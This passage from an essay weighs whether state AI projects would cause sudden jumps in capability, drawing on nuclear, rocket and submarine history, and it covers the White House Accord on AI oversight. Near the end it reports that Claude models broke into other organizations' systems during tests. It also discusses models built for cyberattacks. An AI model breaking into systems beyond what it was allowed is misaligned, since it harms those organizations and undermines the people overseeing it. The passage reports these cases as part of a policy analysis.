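The 1919 plane was a converted bomber, but its crew were competing for a newspaper's cash prize. The other six events were an Egyptian pyramid, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge and a high-temperature superconductor.

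The four-out-of-ten figure is weak evidence about whether military projects cause jumps, because the researchers picked trends that people already suspected of jumping, and nobody has counted the military technologies that improved smoothly. AI Impacts (2015) describes the results as at most a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump.

The study's averages are also hard to apply to AI. Large jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1 percent per trend per year, which would make one unlikely in any given decade. But they also made up 1.4 percent of all new records, and AI developers set records far more often than shipbuilders did. If the frontier advanced ten times a year, 1.4 percent per record would mean a 13 percent chance of a large jump every year. The two AI trends in the study fit the lower yearly rate better. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead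 of the trend in 2008 stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short image-recognition trend.

### Money and thresholds

A sudden rise in spending can bring years of progress forward. Grace lists the Manhattan Project's cost among the possible reasons for the nuclear jump, since nobody had spent nearly as much on explosives research before. But heavy spending can also produce a record that nobody beats for a long time. In about a century of pyramid building, the Egyptians raised the height record from 13 meters to 146.5 meters, and nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. The Great Eastern, a ship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money for years, and apparently nobody built a larger one for four decades.

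This mechanism should be weaker in AI than in nuclear physics. The uranium work started from almost nothing, but private companies were already spending heavily on AI while officials were still discussing a project. Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when many people are already working hard to improve them.

Practical thresholds explain the two Atlantic crossings better than money does. Airplanes improved gradually from 1903, but that progress did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Once they could, the record reflected 16 years of gains in speed at once.

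For missiles the threshold was stricter. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so a given range requires a certain speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, and assuming the most efficient launch angle:

average speed over the ground = √(gravity × distance ÷ 2)

This gives about 8,000 miles an hour for 1,600 miles. The first missile that could cross the Atlantic therefore had to do so many times faster than any bomber. Grace points out that someone could have predicted this jump by comparing the steady progress of rockets with that of planes.

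Nuclear weapons also involve a threshold, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. But Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this explains very little of the jump in explosive power. Scientists discovered fission less than seven years before the first bomb. If they had started with weak bombs and improved them gradually over that time, each year would still have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. She sees no obvious counterpart in AI to that gap.

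### One feature at any price

The Paris Gun shelled Paris from 75 miles away during the First World War. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrel quickly and could hit only something the size of a city. Germany accepted these limits because it wanted to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

The same pattern appears across the study. The 16 trends that tracked one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including the smaller and less certain ones. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. A buyer willing to sacrifice everything else can push one feature far ahead of its trend, and armies are often such buyers.

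Nuclear weapons look much less abrupt when measured by cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an additional early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT had cost about $10,000. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by the end of 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. The TNT figure leaves out the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb, so the comparison somewhat favors TNT. The bomb let a single plane destroy a city, but it did not clearly give more explosive power per dollar.

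A security agency might treat AI the same way. It could train a model to attack computer networks and ignore how much the model costs to run or how poorly it does unrelated tasks, such as writing marketing copy. That model might leap ahead on cyberattacks while general AI capabilities improved at their usual pace. A company that sells to millions of customers has less reason to build such a lopsided model, though it might still do so by accident.

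### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Secrecy can make steady progress look like a jump. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need, because anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient holds the key that unlocks it. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that this was possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974.

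GCHQ kept this work secret until December 1997. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, and three researchers at MIT rediscovered essentially the same method as Cocks in 1977. The public saw a centuries-old problem suddenly solved, although GCHQ had reached the solution in three steps over about four years.

If GCHQ had announced its work on public-key cryptography in 1975, academic cryptographers would have gained several years of progress in a day. But they caught up independently within about four years of Cocks's discovery, so the 1997 announcement corrected the historical record without advancing the technology. A secret lead can produce a large jump only if outsiders don't catch up first.

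A rival's progress can also look abrupt. The Soviet bomb test of 1949 came about four years before the CIA expected it, but Soviet physicists had watched their reactor and bomb design progress for years.

The public sees a jump when the delay before release changes, for example when a project stays silent for three years and then shows its best model. The people working there might have seen a slightly better model every month. If the project had instead released every model one year late, the public would have seen the same smooth curve shifted by a year.

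### How large a jump chips could buy

Training compute grows so quickly that even an enormous increase equals only a few years of normal growth. The table below uses the formula from the estimate for pooling chips, first with the fourfold yearly growth that Berg and Ho assumed, then with a newer estimate of fivefold yearly growth since 2020 from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Increase in training compute | Years gained at fourfold growth | Years gained at fivefold growth |
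|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times (pooling American chips) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 times (pooling, and using more of the chips in one run) | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 2,250 times (the step from the best chemical explosive to the atomic bomb) | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| 1 million times | 10 | 8.6 |
| 10 million times | 11.6 | 10 |

Explosives took a thousand years to become four times as powerful, while training compute has been quadrupling every year. At those rates, the step that would have taken explosives more than 5,500 years would take training compute about five and a half. A technology that already improves this fast is hard to push many years ahead of its trend.

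A ten-year jump would need roughly a million times more training compute. Starting from Grok 3, that would be a run of about 4 × 10³² FLOP, which no budget could buy by 2027. It would be about 2,000 times the size of the run Berg and Ho imagined, which already used nearly every AI chip in the United States.

The multiple from pooling depends on whose chips the government takes. Merging only the leading laboratories could not produce a multiple of 4.5, because much of the world's AI compute belongs to other users, such as businesses that run their own models. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories to hold a much larger share within a few years. If so, the one-time gain from pooling will shrink, because it equals one divided by the leading developer's share.

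Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes larger jumps look possible. Berg and Ho's run would be 2,000 times larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, equal to about five and a half years of fourfold annual growth. But the government could get much of this increase without merging any companies. Epoch AI's list of data centers puts Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, that site alone could train a model with 100 times 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

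These figures also overstate capability, because progress has come from better methods as well as more compute. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a run 2,000 times larger is about 2.4 years ahead, and one 100 times larger is less than 1.5 years.

More compute also gives fairly predictable progress. Scaling laws describe a regular relationship between the size of a training run and how well the model predicts text. Caputo (2025) argues that these laws have let regulators roughly estimate a new model's abilities from the compute used to train it. But how well a model predicts text is easier to forecast than its particular abilities. When OpenAI published its text prediction scores in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score.

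### Small steps across a threshold

A small gain in compute could still cause a large change in what people can do with a model. Long tasks make this likely, because the model has to get every step right or notice its mistakes. If the steps are independent:

chance of finishing = (chance of getting one step right)ⁿ

In a computer attack with 32 steps, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes about 3 percent of its attempts. At 95 percent it completes 19 percent, and at 99 percent it completes 72 percent. Small improvements in the model's reliability at each step would take an attacker from almost always failing to usually succeeding.

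Something similar happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. It was the first model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. *How good is Mythos?* points out that an older model, Opus 4.6, had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so the underlying improvement was much smaller than the change from unsolved to solved suggests.

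Mythos Preview was still ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of them about exploiting known software flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend among earlier models since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. The two models had looked nearly equal at first, partly because many of the tests were too easy to separate them and partly because some results came from an earlier version of Mythos.

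The evidence about finding new flaws is weaker. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organizations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for vulnerabilities, so people were searching much harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

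Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that outside estimates put Mythos on trend in Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, while Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long tasks, which matter more for speeding up AI research.

Seven months is far below the ten-year minimum for a jump in the AI Impacts study. But even a small jump can catch people unprepared. Epoch AI concluded that wide access to models like Mythos would probably force companies to patch software much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. A model that a government trained mainly for hacking could be further ahead of its trend than Mythos was.

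### AI that speeds up AI research

The mechanism most likely to produce a large jump is AI that improves AI. People sometimes compare this to the chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which does little until the pile reaches a critical size. Grace notes that this analogy is about how a single pile behaves, not why nuclear weapons were such a large advance over TNT, so the history of explosives does not support the analogy.

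A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that two years of progress at the old pace make AI good enough to double the speed of research. The next doubling might need the same amount of progress or, if good ideas become harder to find, twice as much. These numbers are invented:

| Speed of research | Progress needed for the next doubling, if ideas stay equally easy to find | Time taken | Progress needed, if ideas get harder to find | Time taken |
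|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 2 years' worth | 24 months | 2 years' worth | 24 months |
| 2× | 2 years' worth | 12 months | 4 years' worth | 24 months |
| 4× | 2 years' worth | 6 months | 8 years' worth | 24 months |
| 8× | 2 years' worth | 3 months | 16 years' worth | 24 months |
| 16× | 2 years' worth | 6 weeks | 32 years' worth | 24 months |

If ideas stay equally easy to find, a decade of progress takes less than a year once research runs at four times its old speed. Aschenbrenner predicts this kind of acceleration. If ideas get harder to find at the rate in the table, progress still becomes very fast, but each year brings only about 40 percent more progress than the one before, so no single year looks like a jump.

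A shortage of chips could also slow the process. Under the formula that Tadepalli used for Anthropic, doubling the speed of research without more chips takes about 3.5 times as much research labor. AI systems can supply that labor, but the chips they run on are then unavailable for experiments.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the process has begun. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a likely range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help, less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion about bottlenecks because Anthropic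 removed that analysis from the published version of the assessment.

Others think the effect is much smaller. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent. Engineering is just one part of research, and progress also depends on chips and data.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used companies' records of their own work to check forecasts of the longest tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a person. The task lengths extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times longer than those in OpenAI's records and 41 times longer than those in Google's. The gap grew between June and October. Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rely on benchmarks. It weakens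 METR's estimate of the current speedup less, because METR also had access to Anthropic's training data and interviewed its staff.

State control could speed up or slow down this process. A pooled project would have more chips for experiments, and a faster start would bring every later doubling forward. Losing its best researchers or having to wait for approvals would delay those doublings. Because early differences grow in a feedback loop, mobilization just before research becomes automated could matter far more than its one-year gain in training compute suggests.

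The pace of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends in the AI Impacts study, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If this pattern holds for AI, a visible jump would be a warning that faster progress was coming.

### Models that only their developers have seen

Companies already have models that the public has not seen, and leaving them out changes the apparent pattern of progress. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. With unreleased models included, METR's chart shows a faster rate of progress that one jump cannot explain.

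In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong replotted the same data and found that both could be true. A jump at Mythos fits well if the later models also improve about 1.6 times as fast as the earlier ones. There are too few models to separate these explanations very well.

Private models were still ahead of public ones in December. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's article shows three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the last scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. If Anthropic released only the November model, customers would see all at once an improvement that its employees had seen in stages.

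Scores that OpenAI published two weeks earlier showed an even sharper change. Pachocki (2026) released the company's scores for predicting text in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, while acknowledging that they would help competitors see where OpenAI stood. Cotra and Denain found a sevenfold speedup in these scores, so eight months of progress at the new rate equals nearly five years at the old one.

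That progress came through several models rather than one, starting with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's earlier models had barely improved on this measure in almost three years, because the company's progress came from later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of data.

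A secret national project could hide progress for much longer than companies do. Companies need customers, so they rarely hold back their best work for long, while a security agency can use a model for years without selling it. Officials inside the project would see each improvement as it came, but the public, other companies and foreign governments would not. Publishing a loss curve would only partly inform these outsiders because, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning.

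## What has mobilization done to safety culture?

Governments in a security race have often taken risks they would have refused in ordinary times, and hidden the results from the people exposed. American and Soviet weapons plants spread radioactive material over farms and rivers, and rushed tests killed scientists, soldiers and astronauts. But the US Navy, under the same Cold War pressure, created two of the strictest safety programs in any industry. Safety also affects pace, because a serious accident can stop a program for months.

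### Risks taken in wartime

In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered a group of physicists in Berkeley to discuss how a bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether its heat could make the nitrogen in the air fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. Such a fire can spread only if:

energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

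Hans Bethe, another member of the group, calculated that this was practically impossible. Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in 1946, a year after the first test, and found that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it at any temperature. They still recommended further study because they had little experimental data. The project's scientists took its most extreme risk seriously and got the answer right, but the report stayed secret until 1973, so only people inside the bomb program could check the work before then.

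More ordinary dangers got less attention. Under a practice called compartmentalization, the Army told workers only what their tasks required, so those at the Oak Ridge enrichment plants did not know that too much enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a visitor from Los Alamos found them handling large amounts of it in solution, where a chain reaction starts more easily. The Army objected to telling them why this was unsafe, but gave way after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant unless they were told.

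Los Alamos also had fatal accidents. On August 21, 1945, six days after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night when he dropped a heavy metal brick onto a plutonium core. This set off a brief chain reaction, and he died 25 days later. In May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell above the same core when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory then banned doing such experiments by hand and had operators run them by remote control from a quarter of a mile away. The race against Germany and Japan was over before both accidents, so wartime habits seem to have outlasted the deadline.

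At Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State, the risk fell on the neighbors as well. DuPont, the contractor, proposed an evacuation drill during the war. General Groves refused because he thought it would cause "a complete breakdown in the security of the project", according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, known as ACHRE. President Clinton set up this committee of outside experts in the 1990s to investigate Cold War radiation research. It found that Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947. (A curie is a unit of radioactivity.)

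Safety practices improved once the urgency passed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, took over the bomb program from the Army in January 1947, and its safety advisers concluded that wartime levels of risk were no longer appropriate. By 1949 Hanford's daily iodine emissions had fallen by a factor of 1,000.

### The Green Run

On December 3, 1949, Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131 in a single operation. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August, and the Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. Hanford's routine emissions had become too faint to practice on.

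Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so plants let used fuel cool before dissolving it:

share of iodine-131 left = (1/2)^(days of cooling ÷ 8)

Hanford usually let irradiated fuel cool for 90 to 100 days before processing it, which leaves less than 0.05 percent of the iodine-131. For this test, later called the Green Run, it waited only 16 days, which leaves 25 percent. That is at least 600 times as much. Operators also switched off the scrubbers that normally caught about 90 percent of the iodine.

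The weather turned out badly, but the scientist in charge went ahead. He later recalled no pressure from the Air Force. The cloud stayed over the area for days, and some plants near Hanford had up to 400 times the permitted level of contamination. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the danger to personnel negligible but wrote that his radiation safety staff would resist repeating the test.

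ACHRE also judged the health risk negligible in retrospect, but this was partly luck. Goodman, a physicist on the committee's staff, points out that the cows near Hanford were off the pastures only because it was December. If they had been grazing on the contaminated grass, people could have received most of their radioactive iodine through the milk, a route nobody understood in 1949. He found no sign that anyone had weighed the risk against the benefit, or that American intelligence gained anything lasting. A federally funded study completed in 2002 found no link between estimated iodine doses and thyroid disease in people who grew up near the plant.

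Hanford's secrecy did more measurable damage than the iodine it released. In 1946 Hanford sent an employee to local farms, posing under a false name as a Department of Agriculture specialist, to measure iodine in the animals' thyroids. By the 1990s many residents no longer believed official statements about their health, including reassuring ones.

Much of this secrecy protected the agency from the American public. During the 1940s, doctors working with the bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, mostly without telling them. ACHRE found that in 1947 the AEC decided to keep such experiments secret because it feared bad publicity and "legal suits". According to Goodman, the AEC's insurance branch then got a formal say in which documents to release. An agency that can avoid lawsuits by classifying its mistakes has less reason to prevent them.

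### Castle Bravo

The AEC tested a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, on March 1, 1954. The Los Alamos physicists who had been right about the atmosphere designed the bomb and underestimated its yield. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, 2.5 times the 6 million that planners expected. The usual explanation is that the designers treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert when it was not, though the official account of the error remains classified, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

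Because the bomb exploded on a coral reef, it threw up huge amounts of radioactive debris. The islanders of Rongelap, 110 miles away, waited two days for evacuation, and some islands stayed uninhabitable for years. The United States had moved people out of the area before its 1946 tests but had not thought it necessary this time.

The Navy had drawn a danger zone of 57,000 square miles around the site to keep foreigners from learning about the tests, not to protect health. A Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, was 14 miles outside the zone when ash fell on the crew. Later research put their dose at 290 roentgens, about 74 times the maximum for AEC workers. American specialists refused, for security reasons, to tell the men's Japanese doctors what the ash contained. One of the 23 crewmen died that September from liver trouble that the radiation may have worsened.

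The US government paid Japan $2 million in January 1955 but paid the exposed Marshall Islanders nothing until the mid-1960s. A later claims tribunal ran short of money, and the Supreme Court rejected the islanders' petition for more in 2010, according to the Nuclear Museum.

The *Lucky Dragon*'s return to port on March 14 made the accident public and did more to change policy than any internal review. The US military soon made the danger zone ten times larger. Worldwide protests over the accident helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning atmospheric tests.

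### Soviet plants and rockets

The Soviet Union built its plutonium plant, Mayak, in a closed city in the Urals that did not appear on maps. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, ran the program, and managers knew they could be punished for failure. When fuel in the first reactor began to leak in early 1949, they had workers pull out thousands of radioactive fuel slugs and sort them by hand to save scarce uranium, according to the biologist and historian Zhores Medvedev. The plant also poured liquid waste into the Techa River, and the government eventually moved about 7,500 people away from its banks.

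On September 29, 1957, a buried tank holding more than 70 tons of radioactive waste exploded after its cooling system failed and the waste dried out. The explosion, known as the Kyshtym disaster after the nearest town on the map, released about 20 million curies. Most of this fell close by, but about a tenth spread over a strip of countryside about 300 kilometers long. Officials evacuated about 1,000 people within ten days, but the rest of the roughly 10,000 evacuees waited for months. Nobody died in the blast, and historians still disagree about how many cancers it caused.

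The CIA learned of the accident within a few years and did not tell the public either, perhaps to avoid raising doubts about American plants. Hanford stored similar waste in underground tanks, but Congress did not order a watch list of the most dangerous tanks until 1990, a year after the Soviet government admitted the explosion.

The historian Kate Brown compares the two plants in *Plutopia* (2013). Each government housed its permanent staff in a comfortable, exclusive town and left much of the dirtiest work to temporary workers, soldiers or prisoners. She argues that good pay and schools kept residents quiet about the danger. She estimates that each plant released at least 200 million curies over four decades. The parallel suggests that secrecy and production targets mattered at least as much as the political system, although Americans could eventually force the government to release the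 records.

The Nedelin disaster is the clearest example of a deadline from above overriding safety precautions. In October 1960 engineers at the Baikonur launch site were preparing the first flight of the R-16 missile. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the revolution on November 7. When faults appeared in the fueled rocket, he had the crew repair it on the pad without first draining the fuel, and sat in a chair nearby to hurry them along. On October 24 the second-stage engine fired and ignited the fuel below. The explosion killed Nedelin and at least 70 others, and some estimates of the death toll exceed 120.

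The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and an official commission punished no one. The R-16 made its first flight about three months later. A program that accepts such losses can recover its schedule quickly, so the lack of a long delay does not show that the program is safe.

### A fire that everyone heard about

On January 27, 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo spacecraft on the launch pad, less than four weeks before their planned launch. The cabin contained pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes materials that normally smolder burn violently. A fire started, probably from faulty wiring, and killed all three within about a minute. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove.

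NASA's review board found that, because the rocket carried no fuel, nobody had classed the test as hazardous. More than a year earlier, a NASA general had sent the spacecraft's manufacturer a harsh report about its quality and missed deadlines, and NASA's leaders had not shown it to Congress.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA flew no astronauts for 20 months. It fitted a hatch that opened outward in seconds, replaced flammable materials and put nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. Apollo still met President Kennedy's deadline, and some NASA veterans believe it succeeded because of the redesign.

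Valentin Bondarenko, a Soviet cosmonaut in training, had died in a very similar fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in March 1961. NASA might have acted sooner if it had known, but it could have learned the same lesson from oxygen fires that American researchers had already seen.

The table shows how long the public waited to learn of each event.

| Event | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Green Run, 1949 | 1986 | 36 years |
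| Castle Bravo, 1954 | When the *Lucky Dragon* reached port | 2 weeks |
| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | 1976, by the exiled Medvedev; 1989, by Moscow | 19 and 32 years |
| Nedelin disaster, 1960 | 1989, by Moscow | 28 years |
| Bondarenko's death, 1961 | 1986 | 25 years |
| Loss of the submarine *Thresher*, 1963 | Almost immediately | Hours |
| Apollo 1 fire, 1967 | Almost immediately | Hours |

The largest reforms followed the events that were disclosed soonest. This may partly reflect who died, since a government can hide contaminated milk far more easily than the deaths of famous astronauts.

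### One agency as promoter and police

In 1954 Congress made the AEC responsible for both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as regulator, describes the aim in its *History* as protecting the public without rules so strict that they would hold back the industry. During the 1960s critics attacked the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting as too weak, and by 1974 even supporters of nuclear power wanted to separate the two jobs. President Ford signed the law that did so on October 11, 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC opened the following January, and a separate agency took over research and promotion.

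The split mostly covered civilian power. The bomb plants went to the agency responsible for promoting nuclear energy, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977, and the NRC did not license most of them. The department continued to judge its own safety, and until a court ruled against it in 1984, it argued that federal environmental laws did not fully apply to weapons work. In 1989 the FBI raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado plant that made plutonium parts for bombs. The plant's contractor pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million.

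Citizens had less success in court. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent toward people living downwind of the Nevada test site, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1987 because the law shields officials' policy judgments from such lawsuits. Congress set up a compensation fund in 1990. Outsiders were also slow to learn what had happened. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993) described 13 planned radiation releases, and the known number rose far higher once ACHRE pressed agencies to search their files.

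In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories of accidents by studying the nuclear weapons force. One holds that an organization can run dangerous technology almost without accidents if it has backup systems, strict discipline and a habit of learning from mistakes. The other, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in complicated systems whose parts affect each other quickly. Sagan discovered that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile from a California base where it had just put nuclear warheads on other missiles. Soviet observers could have mistaken the launch for an attack. Sagan mostly sided with the second theory. He argued that military discipline can make people hide errors out of loyalty, and that secrecy keeps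 outsiders from correcting them.

### Rickover's reactors

The Navy's reactor program is the best evidence against Sagan's pessimism. Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, ran it from the late 1940s until 1982 and held posts in the Navy and the AEC at the same time. His first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955, less than three years after construction formally began, so his standards did not keep the program from moving quickly.

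Rickover personally interviewed officers before they could join the program, and he had them study reactor physics rather than just memorize procedures. His own inspectors worked at shipyards and suppliers and reported directly to him, and captains wrote to him about problems on their ships. He also chose simpler designs over more advanced ones. The second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, used liquid sodium as a coolant, which let the reactor run hotter and more efficiently but caused leaks. He had the reactor replaced with a water-cooled one.

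The U.S. Navy reports that its nuclear ships have traveled more than 160 million miles without a reactor accident. This is the Navy's own account, and much of the record is secret, but a meltdown at sea would be hard to hide for 70 years. The Soviet navy, which used similar technology much more hastily, did far worse. A coolant leak on the submarine K-19 in July 1961 killed eight sailors within weeks, and an explosion during refueling killed ten men in 1985.

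Rickover, like the AEC, was responsible for both building reactors and keeping them safe. But his crews lived a few yards from the reactor, and an accident in a foreign port could have ended the whole program. At Hanford, the risk fell mostly on farmers who did not know about it. Rickover also kept his job for more than 30 years, so he would still be in charge when a bad decision went wrong. After he retired, President Reagan set the post's term at eight years, far longer than most military assignments.

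### The submarine safety program

Rickover's control covered only the reactor, and nothing equivalent covered the rest of the submarine. On April 10, 1963, *Thresher*, the Navy's most advanced submarine, sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off Massachusetts with 129 men aboard. According to the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go until it understood the loss.

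A court of inquiry and a congressional committee concluded that a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room of USS Thresher (Eccles 2008, *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher*). Some acoustic specialists think an electrical failure shut down the reactor first. Either way, the crew could not restart the reactor in time, and moisture froze in the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and lifted the boat.

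Before the dive, inspectors had tested 145 of the boat's roughly 3,000 pipe joints with ultrasound and found about 14 percent below standard. If the rest were similar, some 400 joints were weak. Despite this warning, the yard stopped the inspections, which were slowing the work.

The Navy created the Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE) on December 20, 1963, about eight months after *Thresher* sank. Its narrow purpose is to keep water out and bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. Every critical part needs written proof, such as a test result or a measurement, that it meets the standard. If the proof is missing, the Navy treats the part as defective. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who had authority over SUBSAFE's technical requirements, explained the system to Congress in 2003 (*Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). The officer responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a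 requirement alone, because separate technical and safety offices must agree. Auditors regularly check the shipyards, and crews and contractors still study the sinking every year.

Accidents destroyed 16 American submarines between 1915 and 1963. Since then the Navy has lost one at sea, *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had not yet fully certified under its SUBSAFE safety program. Many of the boats lost earlier were primitive, so a fairer comparison is with the three lost between 1945 and 1963. At that rate the Navy would have lost about ten more by 2026. Better technology probably explains part of the improvement.

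A single customer can enforce a standard like this because it pays for every boat, employs the people at risk and can refuse delivery. In an ordinary market, a shipyard that skips inspections can underbid one that does them, and buyers may not notice the difference for years. When one buyer demands proof from every shipyard, skipping inspections no longer wins orders. The buyer also needs engineers good enough to judge the proof, and it must value safety more than speed.

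### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its buying power to seek fewer restrictions, and the company lost military business over its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics can argue that the government punished a company for a safety commitment, which would show other developers that such commitments are expensive. Supporters of the Pentagon can answer that elected governments should decide how the military uses its tools, and that the law already limits surveillance and the use of force. The dispute was about how the military could use AI, so it does not show that the Pentagon wanted less testing or weaker safeguards against accidents. Anthropic kept its limits, but its rivals now have an incentive to set fewer.

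The Pentagon has less leverage over AI companies than the Navy had over shipyards, because it is a very small customer for frontier AI. This weaker leverage made it easier for Anthropic to refuse bad terms, but it would also make it easier to refuse good ones.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company should:

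- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking into systems;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check them too;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this and make sure problems get fixed.

The hacking clause is a response to real events. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models breaking into other organizations' systems during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. These happened at private companies competing for customers, so commercial pressure can weaken safety practice even without military involvement.

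The Accord originally had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to set up the internal teams, hire the auditors and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim for its board committee to meet by then. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that agreed these dates. Trump put him and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of it in October, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

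*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start". Trump described it as morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Like the Navy's system, the Accord separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them. The Navy can refuse delivery, but the Accord's auditors cannot stop a release, and each company hires its own.

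### Have security agencies made testing stricter?

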